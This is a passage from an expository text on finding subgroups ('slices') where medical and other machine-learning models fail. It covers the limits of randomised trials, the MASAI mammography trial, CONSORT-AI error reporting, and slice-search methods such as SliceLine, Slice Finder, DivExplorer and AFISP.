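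This is a limit, not an estimate. The model would reach it only if it found every sick man and all the missed cases were women, and nothing in the review suggests that this happens. The formula measures how much a group's result could vary given the overall figure, and publishing results by group removes that uncertainty only for the groups reported. If the sensitivity for women were exactly 84%, the same formula would apply among women, and the model could still be missing every case in a slice containing a tenth of the women with the disease.

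## What a randomised trial shows about accuracy in a slice

Hospitals usually trust a randomised trial more than an audit of test data, because a trial measures what happens to patients when staff use the tool. In the simplest design, researchers randomly assign each patient to one of two groups, or arms. Staff treat one arm with the tool's help and the other without it, and the researchers compare how the patients fare. Software companies do the same in an A/B test, when they give a new feature to a random half of their users. A successful trial is good evidence that a tool helps on average, but its model may still be no better than chance on a small slice of the patients.

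### The average treatment effect

Each patient has two possible outcomes, one with the tool and one without. Only one of them happens, so nobody can observe the difference between them for a single patient. The average treatment effect is the mean of this difference over all patients. Random assignment makes the trial's arms alike on average in age, severity of illness and every other property patients had beforehand, recorded or not. The difference between the arms' mean outcomes is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average treatment effect.

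If a slice *s* contains a share *w*ₛ of the patients and the average effect within it is ATEₛ, the effects add up in the same way as accuracy does:

ATE = Σ *w*ₛ × ATEₛ

Suppose a trial enrols 20,000 patients, half in each arm, and 10% of patients have a bad outcome without the tool. The tool lowers that rate by 2 percentage points for 95% of patients. The other 5% belong to a slice where the model is no better than chance and its advice misleads doctors, so the rate there rises by 3 points.

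| | Patients per arm | Bad outcomes without the tool | Bad outcomes with the tool | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slice | 500 | 50 (10%) | 65 (13%) | +3 points | 2.0 points |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 950 (10%) | 760 (8%) | −2 points | 0.4 points |
| All patients | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 825 (8.25%) | −1.75 points | 0.4 points |

The standard error is √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*₀), where *p* is the rate of bad outcomes in an arm and *n* is the number of patients. The average benefit is more than four standard errors from zero, so the trial easily detects it. The harm in the slice is only one and a half standard errors from zero. Even if the researchers had named the slice in advance, a trial of this size would detect the harm at the usual 5% level only about a third of the time. To detect it four times out of five, they would need about 71,000 patients.

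They would do better to test whether the tool's effect in the slice differs from its effect on everyone else. That difference is 5 points, with a standard error of about 2.1, so the trial would detect it about two times out of three if they tested only one slice, chosen beforehand. If they tested 20 slices and divided the 5% significance threshold by 20 to allow for that, the chance of detecting this difference would fall to about 28%.

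A trial this large is also unusual. Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, reviewed 86 trials and found a median size of 359 patients. In a trial of that size, a slice with 5% of the patients would have about nine people in each arm.

### Other reasons a trial can miss a weak slice

Trials can miss some of the hardest cases because they often exclude patients with rare conditions, and many tools reject poor-quality inputs. Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, discuss a Google Health system that looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. When eleven clinics in Thailand used it, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, many because of poor lighting, and staff asked those patients to come back another day. Poor internet connections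 also made it hard to upload images. If this deployment had been a trial, patients from well-equipped clinics, who were probably richer, would have been over-represented among those who received a result. Genin and Grote recommend that researchers analyse patients by the arm they were assigned to, as well as analysing those who received the planned care. Analysing by assigned arm includes the rejected patients' outcomes, but it doesn't measure how well the model would have read their images.

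Many trials also measure something other than the model's accuracy. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial of an early-warning system based on nurses' notes, covering about 60,000 admissions to 74 hospital units. In units with the system, in-hospital mortality was lower than in the other units (0.55% versus 0.95%) and patients went home sooner. These results matter most to patients, but they don't show which warnings were right.

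Just over half of the trials in Han and colleagues' review had a diagnostic main endpoint, such as the share of patients in whom doctors found a growth. But 58 of the 86 trials compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who didn't, so the result depends on both the tool and the clinician. A detection rate also leaves out whatever both of them miss. A colonoscopy trial, for example, has no record of a polyp that neither the software nor the endoscopist noticed.

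Clinicians can correct the model's mistakes, which protects patients but also keeps those mistakes from showing up in the trial's results. How much they correct depends partly on their experience. Genin and Grote cite an experiment by Tschandl and colleagues in which dermatologists diagnosed skin cancer with help from an AI. Less experienced doctors tended to accept advice that contradicted their diagnosis, even when they had been very confident in it. Experienced doctors mostly changed their minds only when they were unsure. In the rare cases when they gave up a confident diagnosis to agree with the AI, the change tended to be a mistake. A trial staffed by experienced doctors could therefore show no harm in a slice where junior doctors would make errors. An alert can also have no effect because it comes too late, as when the first Epic sepsis model responded to treatment that had already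 begun.

Often the model does not run for patients in the control arm. Researchers can then compare outcomes between the two arms, but they can check the model's predictions only in the arm where staff acted on them, and acting on a prediction can make it look wrong. Suppose a model correctly flags 100 patients as about to deteriorate, and prompt treatment prevents this in 40 of them. In the records, those 40 look like false alarms. The model will therefore seem less accurate in slices where doctors respond more effectively.

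Finally, most trials cover few places and a limited period. Of the 86 trials in the review, 54 took place at a single centre. The share of patients who belong to a weak slice can be very different elsewhere. In the worked example, the average benefit is 2 − 5*x* points, where *x* is the slice's share of patients. The benefit is 1.75 points when the slice makes up 5% of patients, zero at 40%, and negative above that. If the slice consists of images from an old type of scanner, a hospital that owns only such scanners would harm its patients by following the trial's result. Clinicians' behaviour also changes over time. Genin and Grote expect clinicians to watch a new tool closely during a short trial and perhaps to rely on it too much once it has a good reputation. Corrections that protected patients in the trial may therefore not last.

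### Why Genin and Grote call trials necessary but not sufficient

Genin and Grote assume that an unbiased estimate of an average effect requires random assignment, and they criticise the many studies that tested a model on old images and compared it with a few doctors. But they mainly argue that random assignment only makes the arms alike at the start of a trial, and that much can go wrong afterwards.

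Differences between clinicians are one source of bias. Suppose a trial has three senior and three junior clinicians, and the researchers randomly choose three to use the tool. There is a one-in-ten chance that all the senior clinicians end up in the same arm, and their patients would probably do better with or without the tool. Genin and Grote prefer to assign patients to clinicians first and then randomise each pairing, so that every clinician works both with and without the tool. The problem persists even in trials with many patients. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports on a trial with 15,965 patients but only 39 physicians. If the tool fails on a slice, the harm to patients depends on how those 39 physicians respond.

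Clinicians can also bias a trial if they work harder, or relax, when they know they have the tool. A Chinese colonoscopy trial by Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this by hiding which arm was which. In the AI arm, an observer with a laser pointer showed the endoscopist where the software had marked a possible polyp. In the control arm, the observer pointed out a sham system's false alerts, on things like bubbles and wrinkles in the bowel wall. Genin and Grote object that this compares help with distraction and so makes the tool look more useful than it is.

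Genin and Grote want more from a trial than an unbiased average. They want researchers to find out how the tool changed diagnoses and treatments, and to check that any improvement is stable over time, across patients' characteristics, and among clinicians with different experience. They could discuss only seven trials, and there have been many more since, but their argument doesn't depend on the number. However, a trial could meet all these demands and still miss a slice that nobody has recorded, just as a group audit could.

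There is also an ethical reason to examine a model's accuracy before a trial starts. Doctors may normally randomise patients only under clinical equipoise, when experts are uncertain which arm is better. If earlier tests have found the model no better than chance on some slice, there is much less uncertainty for the patients in it, and it's hard to justify giving their doctors the model's advice. Excluding these patients protects them during the trial, but the trial then produces no evidence about them, and its report should state that the result does not apply to them.

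### The case for relying on trials

One could still argue that a good trial matters more than a search for weak slices, because a trial can catch harms that no analysis of accuracy would find. Wang and colleagues' software helped doctors find more small polyps, but experts dispute whether removing polyps of that size prevents cancer, and each discovery can lead to biopsies and further treatment. Each of those polyps would count as a success in a test of accuracy. Tools can also slow doctors down. Of the 52 trials in Han and colleagues' review that measured time, 13 found that the work took significantly longer with AI. Genin and Grote describe a trial of software for diagnosing childhood cataracts in which the AI was less accurate than senior consultants, although an earlier study on existing data had favoured the AI.

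A tool that is no better than chance in a slice may also do no harm there. If radiologists know that a tool is useless on images with metal implants, they will ignore it on those images, and it will have no effect on those patients' care. Doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing exactly which patients benefit, and later trials have failed to repeat many subgroup findings. Demanding proof of benefit in every slice would keep useful tools away from patients. In the worked example, using the tool on 100,000 patients would cause 150 extra bad outcomes in the slice and prevent 1,900 outside it.

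These are good reasons to run trials, and a hospital that had to choose between using the tool for everyone and not using it at all should use it. But hospitals can usually switch the tool off for just the slice. That would prevent all 1,900 bad outcomes without causing the other 150, but it's possible only if someone has found the slice. The argument that doctors will ignore bad advice also depends on their being able to recognise the slice. They can learn to distrust a tool on images with implants because they can see the implants, but they have no such cue when the slice depends on a scanner setting or a mixture of features that nobody has noticed. Researchers have to measure whether doctors follow the tool in a particular slice, and few trials have enough patients to do so for small slices.

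### What the MASAI trial reported

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, was more than five times the size of the imaginary trial above. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. According to Lund University, the AI in the trial gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women screened from April 2021 to December 2022.

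The trial's main endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The researchers also reported sensitivity by age, breast density and type of cancer. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) gives the figures for women with extremely dense breasts. *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* (Allegretto) gives those for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue.

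| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity, all cancers | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Sensitivity, extremely dense breasts | 71.1% | 60.0% |
| Sensitivity, in-situ cancers | 90.7% | 91.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial met its aim of ruling out an increase of 20% or more in the interval cancer rate. The rate with AI was 12% lower, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and breast densities, but it did not extend to in-situ cancers. Gommers and colleagues also report that fewer interval cancers in the AI arm were invasive (75, compared with 89) and fewer were larger than two centimetres or otherwise advanced (38, compared with 48).

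This is better reporting on subgroups than most trials offer, and it makes a serious failure in any of the large reported groups unlikely. A serious failure in a small slice is much harder to rule out. The published rates imply about 420 cancers in the AI arm, of which screening found about 338. A slice with 5% of the 420 cancers would have 21. If screening found 17 of those, the Wilson interval for sensitivity would run from 60% to 92%.

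The reported sensitivity is also for radiologists and AI together. Allegretto reports that the AI reduced the number of readings by 44%, which implies that roughly one examination in eight still had a second reader. If the AI's scores were random in some slice, about seven in eight of the cancers there would go to a single radiologist. If one radiologist finds 65% of cancers and two find 74%, sensitivity in the slice would be about 66%. Among 21 cancers, that is fewer than two extra misses compared with ordinary double reading. No analysis of the trial's outcomes could detect so small a difference, even though the model would be useless in the slice.

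The gain in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Two random groups of the same size should contain about the same number of cancers, but the published rates imply about 420 known cancers with AI and about 355 without. Most of the gain came from about 76 extra cancers found at screening, while interval cancers fell by only about 11. Some of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced years later, and finding those early may help, but some might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up should help settle this, and the researchers plan to study the next screening round.

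MASAI used one brand of mammography machine, one AI product and one round of screening at four Swedish sites, and it had no data on race or ethnicity, as Hall notes. This limits what the trial can show about women screened elsewhere, though it doesn't undermine the average result for the women who took part.

### What trials report about a model's errors

Most medical journals expect reports of trials to follow a checklist called CONSORT. An extension for AI, CONSORT-AI, appeared in 2020 as *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. Under item 19, researchers should describe the results of any analysis of the model's errors and how they identified those errors. If they neither planned nor did such an analysis, they should explain why. The guidelines include this item because AI systems can make errors that are hard to foresee, and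 reporting them helps to show "when, and for which populations, the intervention can be safely implemented".

That purpose comes close to requiring a search for weak slices, but the item requires much less. It does not specify which errors to count or require researchers to look for patterns, and they can satisfy it by giving a good reason for not analysing errors.

*Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* (Zhong, Zhu and Huang, 2025) found that only two of 19 published trials met item 19. The AI in these trials ranged from risk scores to large language models. Of 21 trial protocols, five met the matching item in the protocol guideline, which asks for plans to analyse errors. Only two of the 19 trials explained how they handled missing or poor-quality inputs, so readers can't tell whether anything like the Thai rejections happened in the others.

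The figures are somewhat better in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, a review of trials of systems that produce text or other content. It found that 36.5% of reports fully met item 19, but none explained how the researchers handled poor-quality inputs. The two reviews covered different kinds of trial, and reviewers can differ over what counts as meeting an item. It also isn't always clear what an error would be. A wrong diagnosis is easy to count once the right one is known, but there may be no agreed list of mistakes for a chatbot that counsels patients.

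### Trial designs that would help

The most useful change would be to run the model on every patient but hide its output from staff in the control arm, which researchers call running the model silently. Researchers could then compare the control arm's predictions, which nobody had acted on, with what happened to those patients. Medical Economics (2024) describes a study of 2,740 adults in four units at the Mount Sinai Hospital in New York that did this with a model that predicted which patients would deteriorate. In some units the software sent alerts to staff, and in others it generated the alerts without sending them. The study was not randomised, so patients in the two sets of units may have differed in other ways, but a randomised trial could use the same arrangement.

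Silent predictions can reveal a weak slice in data where a comparison of outcomes would miss it. The control arm of the worked example has 500 patients in the slice, 50 of them with bad outcomes. If the model's scores there are random, its AUROC will have a standard error of √((50 + 450 + 1)/(12 × 50 × 450)), or about 0.04, so it will nearly always fall between 0.42 and 0.58. A model with an AUROC of 0.80 elsewhere would clearly be worse in this slice. The same trial had only a one-in-three chance of detecting the harm to these patients by comparing outcomes, because outcomes depend on many things besides the model.

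When the model runs silently in the control arm, doctors still treat patients on their own judgement, so the results show how well the model predicts outcomes under ordinary care, not what would happen without treatment. The model may also produce a correct warning that nobody at the bedside sees. The usual justification is equipoise, meaning that nobody knows before the trial whether the warnings help, but researchers should agree in advance on when to stop the trial if the warnings clearly help.

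When the inputs can be stored, the model can run on them later. Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI trial, told Allegretto that the team was running the same AI on the control arm's mammograms. They want to compare how radiologists did with and without AI on examinations that the AI rated as low or high risk. They are also reviewing the interval cancers to see which ones were visible on the original images. This would separate cancers that someone could have found from those that grew later, and should show the model's own errors much more clearly than the trial's main results do.

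Researchers can also use trial data to search for slices, as long as they first divide the patients at random and keep one part for confirmation, because a slice picked for its poor results will usually look worse than it is. If they split the control arm of the worked example in half, each half would have about 250 patients from the slice and 25 bad outcomes. The standard error of the AUROC would rise to about 0.06, still small enough to distinguish random scores from an AUROC of 0.80. Reusing a trial this way is practical. AONL's *AI tool shows promise in predicting deteriorating patient condition* describes researchers using a trial with more than 10,400 patient visits to check the accuracy of a model built five years before the COVID-19 pandemic. The model remained accurate as clinical practice changed, and it was particularly good at predicting declines caused by breathing problems.

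Two kinds of record would make such a search much more informative. If clinicians note their own judgement before they see the model's output, researchers can see where clinicians followed bad advice and where they overruled it. If the trial keeps every input the tool rejected, along with the patient's eventual diagnosis, researchers can check whether the rejected cases have something in common.

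## Searching for slices by recorded attributes

Anyone with a model's predictions and the correct answers, whether from a silent trial or an ordinary test set, can use a computer to search for weak slices. The most direct method uses a table with one row per case. Most columns hold recorded attributes, such as scanner type, age band or time of admission, and one marks the prediction as right or wrong. The computer looks for combinations of attribute values, such as "over 80 and portable machine", where wrong predictions are unusually common. The attributes need not be inputs to the model. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) applies this kind of search to images of pedestrians, using attributes such as gender and how much of the person is hidden from view.

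The number of candidate slices grows quickly with the number of conditions. With 20 attributes of five values each, there are 20 × 5 = 100 slices with one condition. There are 190 pairs of attributes and 25 combinations of values for each pair, which gives 4,750 slices with two conditions. Three conditions give 1,140 × 125 = 142,500. With any number of conditions, the total is 6²⁰ − 1, or about 3.7 quadrillion, because each attribute either takes one of its five values or is unrestricted.

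Most of these slices are tiny or empty. In a test set of 10,000 cases, a slice with three conditions contains 80 cases on average, and a slice with four contains 16. Analysts therefore set a minimum size. *AutoSlicer* (2022) reports that, on an electricity dataset, a minimum of 50 cases cut the number of candidate slices by 58.3%, and raising it to 100 cut the rest by 33.4%. Kearns and colleagues proved that no fast method is guaranteed to work on very large collections of groups, but a limit of two or three conditions often leaves few enough slices to check them all.

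### How SliceLine scores a slice

A slice with a high error rate may contain only a few cases, so a search has to weigh error against size. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, do this with a single score:

score = *α* × (slice error rate / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − *α*) × (*n*/|*S*| − 1)

Here *n* is the number of cases in the dataset, |*S*| is the number in the slice, and *α* is a weight between 0 and 1 that the analyst chooses. The first part raises the score when the slice's error rate is high, and the second lowers it when the slice is small. The whole dataset scores 0, and SliceLine reports only slices that score above 0.

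The hidden slice in the scan-triage example has 500 of the 10,000 scans and an error rate of 50%, compared with 10% overall. Its SliceLine score is *α* × (5 − 1) − (1 − *α*) × (20 − 1), or 23*α* − 19. At *α* = 0.95, the value used in most of the paper's experiments, the score is 2.85. SliceLine would then report the slice if its property were in the table. At *α* = 0.5, the score is −7.5.

The paper describes *α* = 0.5 as the balanced setting and lists it as the default in its pseudocode, but no slice can score above 0 at that setting. The ratio of the slice's error rate to the overall rate equals *n*/|*S*| times the slice's share of all errors. That share is at most 1, so the reward can never exceed the penalty. In general, a slice scores above 0 only if its share of the errors exceeds its share of the cases by more than (1 − *α*)/*α* times the share of cases outside it. At *α* = 0.95, that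 is about five percentage points for a small slice. A slice of 100 scans at chance would contain 50 of the triage model's 1,000 errors, or 5% of the errors and 1% of the cases. SliceLine would discard it because the difference is only four points.

The weight also determines which slice comes first. Suppose the table of scans contains two other slices, a large one with a mild fault and a small one with a severe fault.

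| Slice | Error rate | *α* = 0.82 | *α* = 0.90 | *α* = 0.95 | *α* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 scans | 20% | **0.10** | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 500 scans | 50% | −0.14 | **1.70** | **2.85** | 3.77 |
| 100 scans | 60% | −13.72 | −5.40 | −0.20 | **3.96** |

The top slice at *α* = 0.99 may be no worse than the slice of 500, since a model that guesses will get 60 or more of 100 scans wrong about 3% of the time. Sagadeeva and Boehm also found that the top slice shrank in real datasets as they raised *α*. No single value of *α* is right for every purpose, so it makes sense to run the search at several.

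SliceLine compares a slice's error rate with the overall rate, not with chance. If the model labels all 500 scans in a slice negative and 50 of them are positive, it does no better than chance there, but its error rate is 10%, the same as its overall rate, and the slice scores −0.95 at *α* = 0.95. To find such a slice, the analyst can search the positive and negative cases separately. If the model misses 10% of all 5,000 positive scans, its 100% error rate on the 50 in this slice is ten times the average, and the slice scores 3.6. The analyst still has to compute the balanced accuracy and AUROC within any slice the search returns.

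### How SliceLine skips candidates

SliceLine starts with slices defined by a single condition and drops any smaller than a minimum size, by default 1% of the data or 32 cases, whichever is larger. It then joins the remaining slices into pairs, scores them, updates its list of the best slices, and goes on to three conditions, four, and so on.

Before it scores a combination, SliceLine calculates the highest score the combination could have. It uses the number of cases in a slice and the number of errors, because adding a condition can never increase either. The error rate alone isn't enough because, as *HiBug2* (2025) explains, adding a condition can raise or lower a slice's average performance, so a mediocre slice may contain a terrible one.

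Suppose the model made 90 errors on 800 scans from an old scanner and 100 errors on 1,000 scans from the night shift. At most 800 scans can meet both conditions, with at most 90 errors among them. The score would be highest if all 90 errors fell in a slice of the minimum size, which is 100 scans here. At *α* = 0.95, that score is 0.95 × (9 − 1) − 0.05 × (100 − 1) = 2.65. If the analyst wants only the best slice and SliceLine has already found the one that scores 2.85, SliceLine can skip this combination and every narrower slice inside it without checking any scans. It never skips a slice that could have made the list, so the results are exact up to the chosen number of conditions.

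How much time this saves depends on the data. On a census dataset of 32,561 people, a search with up to three conditions took 5.6 seconds. An advertising dataset had 192 million rows and about 76 million attribute values, but only 209 of those values met the minimum size. A computer cluster finished a search of that dataset with up to six conditions in under 45 minutes. On three other datasets, which had thousands of common values or strongly correlated attributes, Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four conditions.

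The output is a short list of slices with their conditions, scores, sizes and errors. DataDome's *Using Sliceline to Spot ML Model Errors* applies the search to a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. The top slice contained 38 third-class passengers who were at least 39.5 years old, had boarded at Queenstown and had no parents or children with them. The model's log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, was 0.50 for these passengers and 0.14 overall. DataDome searched the model's training data, so the result shows where the model fits that data poorly. Its errors on new cases could be distributed differently.

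### Slice Finder and DivExplorer

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes Slice Finder, which inspired SliceLine. Slice Finder compares each slice with all the cases outside it instead of combining size and error in one score. The difference in average loss must be statistically significant, after correcting for the number of tests, and large relative to the spread of the losses. The second requirement is measured by an effect size, √2 × (loss inside − loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside). If each error counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0, the triage slice has an effect size of 1.05, where anything over 0.8 is large by a common rule of thumb. A slice of 100 scans at chance would have about the same effect size, so Slice Finder could report it where SliceLine would not. Slice Finder examines slices with fewer conditions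 first and stops dividing a slice once it meets both requirements. This keeps the list short, but if it reports "portable machine" for an error rate of 25%, it never examines "portable machine and over 80", where the model might be at chance. Chung and colleagues tested Slice Finder by flipping labels with 50% probability in chosen slices, which put the model at chance there. The full search recovered these slices better than a decision tree, which cannot return overlapping slices, and much better than clustering.

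DivExplorer measures every combination above the minimum size, including those inside slices that already look bad. In *Looking for Trouble*, Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis define a slice's divergence as its rate of some outcome minus the overall rate. The outcome can be a false positive or a false negative, so DivExplorer can find the slice in which a model labels everything negative. They applied it to COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The false positive rate was 8.8% overall but 30.8% for African American men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offences. Using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, they attributed most of the excess to the prior offences, less to race, and little to sex. The full search can also find problems that no single attribute reveals. In an artificial dataset with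 ten yes-or-no attributes, they flipped half the labels wherever the first three attributes had the same value. DivExplorer found these combinations, although none of the three attributes stood out by itself.

### The best slice at every minimum size

A weight such as *α* commits the analyst to one trade-off between size and error. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, instead look for the most unusual group above any minimum size the user chooses. They show by simulation that multiplying a group's deviation by its size does not remove the noise in small samples. When they sampled 30 cases from a truly unusual group, a larger group that was not unusual ranked above it in more than 20% of trials.

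Yang and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the data divide into regions, with the outcome distributed the same way throughout each one. Under that assumption, some best group above a given size always consists of whole regions plus part of at most one more. Their method, AtomSD, therefore uses a decision tree to estimate the regions and then selects among them. Selecting the best set is hard in the worst case, so AtomSD adds or removes one region at a time, each time making the change that helps most. On 19 datasets with five minimum sizes each, it gave the best result in 78 of 95 comparisons with four other methods. Part of its lead comes from Yang and colleagues running the other methods with fixed settings and scoring them zero whenever they returned no group that was large enough.

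Yang and colleagues look for unusual outcomes of any kind, and their experiments use numerical outcomes rather than right-or-wrong labels. The theorem becomes much simpler when the goal is to find a model's errors. The analyst sorts the regions by error rate and adds them to the group, starting with the highest, until it is large enough. Suppose the worst three regions have 300 scans with 50% errors, 200 with 45%, and 1,500 with 15%. The worst group of at least 500 scans is the first two regions combined, with an error rate of 48%. The worst group of at least 1,000 also includes 500 scans from the third region, which lowers the error rate to 31.5%.

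The result can be a group such as "old scanner, or over 80 with an implant", which SliceLine, Slice Finder and DivExplorer cannot return as one slice because they join conditions only with "and". But the guarantee applies to the true regions. If the analyst learns the regions and measures their error rates on the same cases, the worst regions will look worse than they are.

### A clinical search with AFISP

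AFISP, which researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed for medical models, also begins by finding the part of the data where the model performs worst. In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) tried it on a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate outside intensive care. They built their own version of the Advanced Alert Monitor, a system in use at 19 hospitals, so the results don't measure the original's performance. They trained the model on data from one of five Johns Hopkins hospitals and tested it on 60,998 hospital stays from all five between 2016 and 2021. To define the slices, they chose 91 attributes, including more than 80 illnesses, age, sex, the size of the hospital, and how and when the patient was admitted.

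In the first stage, AFISP estimates the model's expected loss for each patient from the 91 attributes and selects the patients with the highest values. It uses expected loss because selecting by actual loss would just pick out the model's mistakes. Repeating the selection for smaller shares of the data gives a curve of the model's AUROC, which fell from 0.986 on the full dataset to 0.919 on the worst 5%. Subbaswamy and colleagues set the minimum AUROC at 0.944, the score of a simpler model they had trained for comparison. The evaluated model scored below this on the worst 10% of patients.

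In the second stage, AFISP looks for readable rules that distinguish the worst 10% from everyone else. It trains many decision trees and keeps conditions that recur across them, with at most three attributes per rule. At a setting where the rules caught 80% of the worst 10%, they excluded 86% of the other patients.

In the last stage, AFISP tests whether the AUROC of the patients who match each rule is significantly below the minimum, corrects for the number of rules, and drops those with a small effect size. Thirteen slices remained, including these nine:

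| Patients | Number | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia and nonspecific lung disease | 562 | 0.81 (0.78–0.84) |
| Sepsis and acute respiratory failure | 306 | 0.83 (0.79–0.87) |
| Sepsis and anaemia | 606 | 0.85 (0.82–0.88) |
| Acute respiratory failure | 1,137 | 0.89 (0.88–0.91) |
| Acute respiratory failure without bronchitis | 1,095 | 0.89 (0.88–0.91) |
| Sepsis | 1,361 | 0.91 (0.90–0.93) |
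| Hypoxaemia (low blood oxygen) | 1,587 | 0.91 (0.90–0.93) |
| Nonspecific lung disease without infection | 422 | 0.92 (0.90–0.95) |
| Transfer from a nursing facility | 3,035 | 0.93 (0.92–0.94) |

None of the 13 slices is near chance. The lowest AUROC, 0.81, would be respectable for many clinical models. Some of the drop from 0.986 is expected, because a slice of very ill patients offers few easy comparisons with healthier ones. Still, an audit by age and sex would have missed all of these slices, and nine of the 13 involve more than one attribute.

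The *p* values look too small. The interval for lung disease without infection includes the minimum of 0.944, but the paper reports a corrected *p* value below 0.0001 for all 13 slices. This could happen if the test treated the 100 bootstrap resamples as independent observations. AFISP also tested the slices on the same patients it had used to find them. The paper lists lung disease with hypoxaemia twice, with 310 patients and an AUROC of 0.82 in one row and 1,468 patients and 0.89 in the other, so at least one description must be wrong or incomplete.

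AFISP could also overlook a slice at chance if the outcome is rare there. Suppose 1% of the patients in a slice deteriorate and the model gives every one of them a risk of 1%. Its AUROC in the slice is 0.5, but its log loss is only 0.056, because the predicted risk is close to the actual outcome for the 99% who do not deteriorate. A slice in which 30% deteriorate could easily have several times that loss even if the model ranks the patients well, so the first stage would tend to select that slice. This may be one reason so many of the 13 slices consist of seriously ill patients.

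Subbaswamy and colleagues also ran Slice Finder on the same data. It checked 34,716 slices with one or two conditions and reported 748, including all 13 from AFISP. In a separate simulation, they made a model no better than chance on a quarter of 10,000 cases. Slice Finder found this slice in about 95% of 50 runs and AFISP in about 83%, though the difference could be luck (*p* = 0.073). AFISP was much faster with many attributes. For a safety check with a few dozen attributes, Slice Finder's exhaustive search seems the better choice, since AFISP missed this large slice in about one run in six.

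### How these searches fail

None of these methods can identify a property that is missing from the table. Suppose the 500 scans in the hidden slice all show a cable, nobody has recorded this, and 400 of them come from one ward that produced 2,000 scans in total. The ward's error rate will be about 16%, because its other 1,600 scans are ordinary. The search will report the ward as a moderately weak slice, and only someone who looks through its errors will notice the cables. If cables are equally common everywhere, the search will find nothing. A flat AFISP curve therefore means only that the chosen attributes do not reveal a weak slice. A search also cannot discover that a model fails on patients with HIV if the test data include few or none of them, as Subbaswamy and colleagues point out.

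Numerical attributes cause a different problem, because these searches usually work on ranges. If the model is at chance for 500 patients aged 75 to 84, and the table uses the bands 70–79 and 80–89 with 1,000 patients each, both bands will show an error rate of about 18%. Raised error rates in neighbouring bands are a sign of this, and the analyst can move the cut points and search again. Narrower bands help until the combinations become too small. *A Hierarchical Approach to Anomalous Subgroup Discovery* (Pastor, Baralis and de Alfaro, 2023) gives an example from COMPAS, where the false positive rate was 21.9% for defendants with more than three prior offences and 38.4% for those with more than eight. Defendants under 27 with more than eight prior offences made up only 1% of the data, too few for a search with a minimum size of 5%. Those under 27 with more than three made up 5% and had a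 false positive rate of 37.7%. Its method searches over nested ranges, so it can use a narrow range by itself and a wider one in combinations.

A single fault can also appear many times in the results. Of AFISP's 13 slices, eight involved either nonspecific lung disease or acute respiratory failure, and excluding bronchitis removed only 42 of the 1,137 patients with respiratory failure. Slice Finder's 748 slices overlapped even more. Counting the slices would greatly overestimate the number of separate faults. Listing the cases in each slice makes the overlap obvious. DivExplorer can shorten the list of slices by dropping a slice if removing one of its conditions barely changes the divergence.

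Finally, a slice can have many errors because its cases are hard for everyone. The analyst can check this by giving the same cases to a second model or to human experts. The Adelaide auditors did this with radiologists, who also found X-rays of patients over 80 harder to read. If another model does well on the slice, the data contain the information needed and the first model fails to use it. If every model does badly, the inputs may not contain the answer, or the labels may be wrong. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) compared the AUROCs of two models that predict deaths in intensive care across 158 pre-specified groups. In nine groups, the difference between the models was clearly larger than a minimum set in advance, but only one of these groups, patients with a cardiac diagnosis, was large enough for a well-powered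 result. So in a small slice, the comparison may not show whether the errors come from the model or the data. If the model is at chance on the slice, its predictions there are useless even if no other model could do better.

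## Searching for slices in images and text without recorded attributes

A search over recorded attributes will miss the cables in the scan-triage example because the table has no column for them, though they are visible in the scans. Other slice searches therefore work directly on images, text or signals, using the model's predictions and usually the correct labels.

Most of these searches have three steps. An encoder, usually a large neural network trained on other data, turns each case into an embedding. A clustering algorithm then groups cases with similar embeddings, taking the model's predictions or errors into account. Finally, the analyst ranks the groups by performance and looks at the worst ones.

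Grouping the cases is the hard part. If the algorithm uses only embeddings, the groups follow the most obvious differences between images, such as front and side views of the chest, and a fault that affects a few images of each kind may barely raise any group's error rate. A simple remedy is to append each case's loss to its embedding as an extra number. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, found that this often failed to reveal weak slices, probably because one number among hundreds has little effect on the grouping.

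### How Domino groups cases

Their own method, Domino, treats the dataset as a mixture of slices and estimates the properties of each one: its share of the cases, its average embedding and the spread around it, how common each true label is, and how common each prediction is. It chooses these values to maximise

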